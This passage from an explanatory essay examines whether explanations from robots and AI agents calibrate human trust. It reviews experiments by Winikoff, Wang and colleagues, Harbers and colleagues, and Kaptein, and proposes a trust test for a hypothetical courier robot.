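Miller adds that trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. A person who trusts every agent is right about the trustworthy ones only by luck. To test for warranted trust, researchers have to vary how trustworthy the agent is and see whether people's trust changes with it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical test, with reliance as the measure of trust.

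The right amount of reliance also depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose checking a parcel takes 2 minutes and cleaning up a spill in the lift takes 40. If *q* is the chance that the courier takes an open liquid into the lift, sending it alone is worthwhile when

40*q* < 2, or *q* < 5%

A courier that gets 90% of such parcels right is fairly accurate, but users should still check them.

A rise in trust is welcome only if the system is reliable. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That correlation would be worrying if the systems were unreliable.

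### Full, contrastive and no explanations

In the 2026 trial of explanations computed from goal-plan trees, Winikoff collected 161 responses through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got the full explanation of every action, another got the contrastive one, and a third got none. For example, when the robot mixed the batter by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive one was only that it had no mixer.

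After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they completed a longer trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

| Median trust | Full explanation | No explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.5 | 3.67 |

The paper reverses the two medians for full explanations in a later passage, but the order of the three groups is the same either way.

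Contrastive explanations produced significantly higher trust than full ones for the robot (p=0.0086) and the drone (p=0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the test doesn't support what Winikoff writes in the discussion, that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. The drone result is less secure than the robot result because two of the drone's full explanations named the wrong task, which may account for some of the difference between full and contrastive explanations.

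Full explanations lowered people's belief that the system had acted correctly, compared with no explanation, in two of the six scenarios. In these, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula (p=0.010) and a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station (p=0.012). These results are suggestive at best, because Winikoff corrected for comparing three groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios. A simple correction for the six scenarios would require p to be below 0.0083.

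When participants later saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the full one only in these two scenarios. People may want more information and then use it to find fault. Before it left to charge, the drone had accepted a request to guide a first responder. Its full explanation included the fact that it had received no new requests, so a careful reader might ask what happened to the responder.

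The trial doesn't show whether such doubts were mistaken. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, but the trial didn't include a version that behaved badly, so a short reason might have raised trust in a bad robot just as much. Participants also had nothing to lose by trusting, and the trial measured only the trust they reported. Those reports partly reflected attitudes they already had, since trust in technology in general correlated with trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38).

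The analysis covers 104 people. Winikoff removed 30 who had failed at least one attention check, then 27 more whose short and long trust answers differed by 2 or more points out of 10. That limit is strict, since 2 points is only about one step on a five-point scale, and it removed a fifth of the people who had passed the checks. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have had mixed feelings that a single score couldn't capture. The published averages imply that the exclusions left the groups nearly equal in size, with 34 or 35 people in each.

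### A robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) varied both the explanations and the robot's ability. Participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and participants then chose whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant starting the search again.

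One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each version gave its verdict either alone, with a confidence level (such as 78%), or with what each sensor had detected. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed data from 140, with 18 to 31 in each of the six combinations. Each participant did three missions with the same robot.

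| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Reliable, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
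| Reliable, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

The explanations look harmful if we consider only the trust ratings. Without explanations, people trusted the reliable robot, which never made a mistake, 2.08 points more than the faulty one, which missed gunmen. Explanations that gave sensor readings cut that gap to 0.50, and those that gave confidence levels cut it to 0.03.

But people made much better decisions with the faulty robot when it explained itself. The robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so somebody who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. That is better than people did without explanations, but worse than they did with them.

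The published figures allow a rough estimate of how people achieved this. Let *e* be the share of advice that was wrong, *C* the share that people followed, and *K* the share of correct decisions. A correct decision means either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

right advice followed = (*C* + *K* − *e*) / (2(1 − *e*))

wrong advice followed = (*C* − *K* + *e*) / (2*e*)

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
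|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

These are estimates, because failed missions restarted and some groups may have received more wrong advice than others. Still, they suggest that explanations made people more willing to follow good advice and better at spotting bad advice. The first change raises total compliance and the second lowers it, which may be why Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on it. The benefit would not have shown up in a count of how often people obeyed the robot.

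The explanations probably worked because they gave people information about each building. When the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the robot's confidence fell, so a low figure was a useful warning.

Wang and colleagues argue that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That would justify willingness to work with it, but the trust questions were about its ability, which had not changed. Someone who later got the same robot without the confidence messages might rely on it too much. Wang and colleagues were also concerned that people who saw only a confidence level felt they understood how the faulty robot made decisions (5.51 out of 7, against 3.66 with no explanation). People could not have learned from a percentage how the robot made decisions or that its camera was broken.

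With the reliable robot, explanations did not significantly change any of the measures, and people still ignored between 7% and 12% of its advice.

### Better experience, same performance

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues expected explanations to help teams coordinate. In a 2012 experiment, reported in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, they had 16 people each work with a software agent to find and deliver six coloured blocks. The person and the agent couldn't see each other and had to send messages. In one session the agent reported only what it saw and did, such as going to a certain room. In another it also gave its goal, such as looking for an orange block there.

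The teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without (p=0.95). People said they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it explained itself (6.1 against 5.1 out of 7, p=0.030), and 15 of the 16 thought it gave the right amount of information, compared with 6 when it gave no goals. But their ratings of how well they understood its reasons hardly changed (5.9 against 5.7), even though the explanations added those reasons.

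The experiment had so few participants, and their times varied so widely, that it could easily have missed a gain of a minute. Explanations may also have been of little use, since several participants said they had assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, and it did. Harbers and colleagues suggest testing a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt to its weaknesses.

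### Children who followed explained advice less

*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) describes a field study in which 48 children with type 1 diabetes used a health app at home for two and a half to three months. A virtual robot in the app showed them four activities and recommended the top one. Sometimes it added a reason, such as wanting the child to learn to recognise high blood sugar. Sometimes it phrased the reason as an emotion, saying it would be happy if the child learned this.

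*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) reports that children followed 23% of the recommendations given without a reason, 7% of those with a plain reason and 11% of those with an emotional one. The overall effect was significant (p=0.037), but neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple comparisons. When the two kinds were combined, children followed 9% of the explained recommendations, compared with 23% of the unexplained ones (p=0.011). Only 15 children contributed to these comparisons, so the finding needs repeating.

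Kaptein offers three possible reasons. The children may have skipped the longer text and picked an activity at random, they may have thought they already knew what it would teach, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. Random choice seems the least likely, because a child picking at random from four activities would choose the top one 25% of the time, which is close to the figure without explanations. The figure fell to 9% with explanations, so children must have avoided the top activity or closed the screen more often.

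The study recorded which recommendations children followed but did not establish which were worth following. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations helped children use the app sensibly, by skipping lessons they had already mastered, or did harm by leading them to skip lessons they needed. The reasons may also have been unconvincing, because the app chose each one at random from the learning goals the activity served.

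### When an explanation makes people less careful

An explanation can also lead to over-reliance if people treat its presence as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people did this without judging the content of each explanation. It also cites a study in brain imaging where detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. The paper argues against current methods of explanation, so it can't be read as a balanced survey.

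The timing and content of an explanation may affect whether people trust an agent appropriately. In an experiment by Dzindolet and others, people learned before they started why an automated system might make mistakes. Wang and colleagues think this served as an excuse for the system's errors, because it didn't help people tell which pieces of advice were wrong.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people accept bad advice and others resist good advice. People who used a search tool built on a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. In another study, some users hesitated to accept predictions far more accurate than human ones, and explanations did not overcome their hesitation.

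People can also rely too much on an agent that hasn't been explained to them. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a study of 80 people searching for objects with a robot, some participants still trusted a robot that had performed badly. One reasoned that it was probably right because it was "very technological". If everyone in an experiment gets an explanation, researchers could easily mistake this kind of trust for an effect of the explanation.

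Most of this evidence concerns people taking advice, and applies only partly to agents that act. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision aids, which people can choose to use case by case, with systems such as self-driving cars, which people must trust entirely or not at all. The courier robot can be used either way. A user who loads each parcel can check the doubtful ones, but a manager who lets the robot run overnight has to accept all its decisions.

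*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing over-reliance by showing people the conditions in which a robot may fail and giving them a structured first session where they experience its limits. For example, a new user of the courier might watch it misread a label before she sends it out alone.

### From transparency to trust, step by step

Harbers and colleagues argue that insight into an agent's reasoning increases people's trust in it, and that trust makes coordination easier. The full argument from transparency to better results has five steps, and the evidence supports some steps better than others.

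| Step | What the results show |
|---|---|
| The explanation shows how the agent chooses | Wang and colleagues' messages came from the robot's own model, although a confidence level reveals little of it. Two of Winikoff's drone explanations named the wrong task. |
| People who get it understand the agent better | People with the faulty robot said so, and Harbers and colleagues' participants said they knew better what the agent was doing. Nobody tested what they knew. |
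| People who understand the agent better trust it more | Ratings of understanding and trust correlated strongly in Wang and colleagues' study (0.71). In Winikoff's trial, explanations did not raise trust above the level without them. |
| People who trust it more rely on it more | Trust and compliance correlated moderately in Wang and colleagues' study (0.43), but explanations raised trust in the faulty robot without significantly raising compliance. |
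| People who rely on it more get better results | This holds for an agent that is always right. With the faulty robot, people did better by relying on it more selectively. |

The claim that understanding increases trust is the weakest step, because it can't be true of every agent. Someone who learns that the courier reads labels and can't see inside a carton ought to trust it less with juice. It is more defensible to claim that understanding brings trust closer to the level the agent warrants, but a correlation between ratings of understanding and trust doesn't test that. People may also rate their understanding more highly when a robot performs well. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants with the reliable robot rated their understanding at 5.84 out of 7 and those with the faulty one rated theirs at 4.80, although both robots made decisions in the same way.

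Explanations may also improve decisions without these steps. A person can put on protective gear whenever the robot's confidence is below 75% without understanding its reasoning or having a settled view of its ability. If people used the confidence levels this way, the study supports giving them a reliable warning sign, but it provides little evidence about whether a deeper understanding leads to appropriate trust.

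### A trust test for the courier

Miller sets four requirements for a test of whether explanations lead to warranted trust. People must do a task with a measurable result, they must know that misplaced trust will have bad consequences for them, they must be free to choose whether to rely on the agent, and the researchers must vary how trustworthy the agent is. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people went along with an incompetent robot when the consequences were somewhat trivial, so the risk has to be large enough to matter to them.

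The courier's maker could meet these requirements as follows.

1. **Build two couriers that look the same.** One has a sensor that detects liquids. The other relies on labels, and one in ten of the cartons labelled as dry goods contains an open liquid. Participants don't know which courier they have.
2. **Let people watch some practice trips.** Half of those with each courier get the explanation and half don't. Any failures should come at the same points for both halves, because early failures can lower trust more than later ones.
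3. **Give people something to lose.** Everyone starts with a sum of money. Checking a carton costs 2 cents and a spill costs 40.
4. **Ask for a decision before each trip.** The participant either sends the courier alone or checks the carton first. With the labels-only courier, sending it alone costs 4 cents on average (10% of 40), so she should check. With the other courier, checking is a waste.
5. **Ask for a trust rating at the end.** Comparing it with the decisions shows whether people act on the trust they report.

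In the design Miller describes, people make these decisions without seeing the agent's answer or any further explanation. The design suits an explanation meant to teach people about the courier in general, but it would miss the benefit of explanations like the robot scout's confidence levels, which help only if people see them when they decide. To test those, the maker has to show people the courier's message before each decision.

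Alternatively, each participant could get to know both couriers and then choose between them for each job. This needs fewer people, but seeing the couriers side by side may make their differences more obvious than they would be to an office with only one.

Suppose that without an explanation, people send either courier alone 70% of the time. The table shows three possible results of adding one.

| Result | Reliable courier sent alone | Labels-only courier sent alone | Average | Interpretation |
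|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | people have learned which courier to rely on |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | the explanation has put people off both |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | the explanation has persuaded people regardless of quality |

Average reliance falls from 70% to 60% in both results A and B, but A is a success and B is a failure. Result C has the highest average reliance and the most spills, and a false but satisfying explanation could easily produce it. The maker should therefore compare the gap in reliance between the two couriers with and without the explanation. This gap grows from 0 to 60 points in A and stays at 0 in B and C.

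If reliance falls for both couriers, the explanation may be too long or confusing, as Winikoff suspects of the full explanations in his trial, or it may draw attention to risks that both couriers already handle well. Testing a shorter version with the same content would help to separate these causes. If reliance recovers only for the reliable courier, length was probably the problem. If it recovers for both, the shorter text no longer discourages people from relying on the couriers, but they still can't tell which one needs checking.
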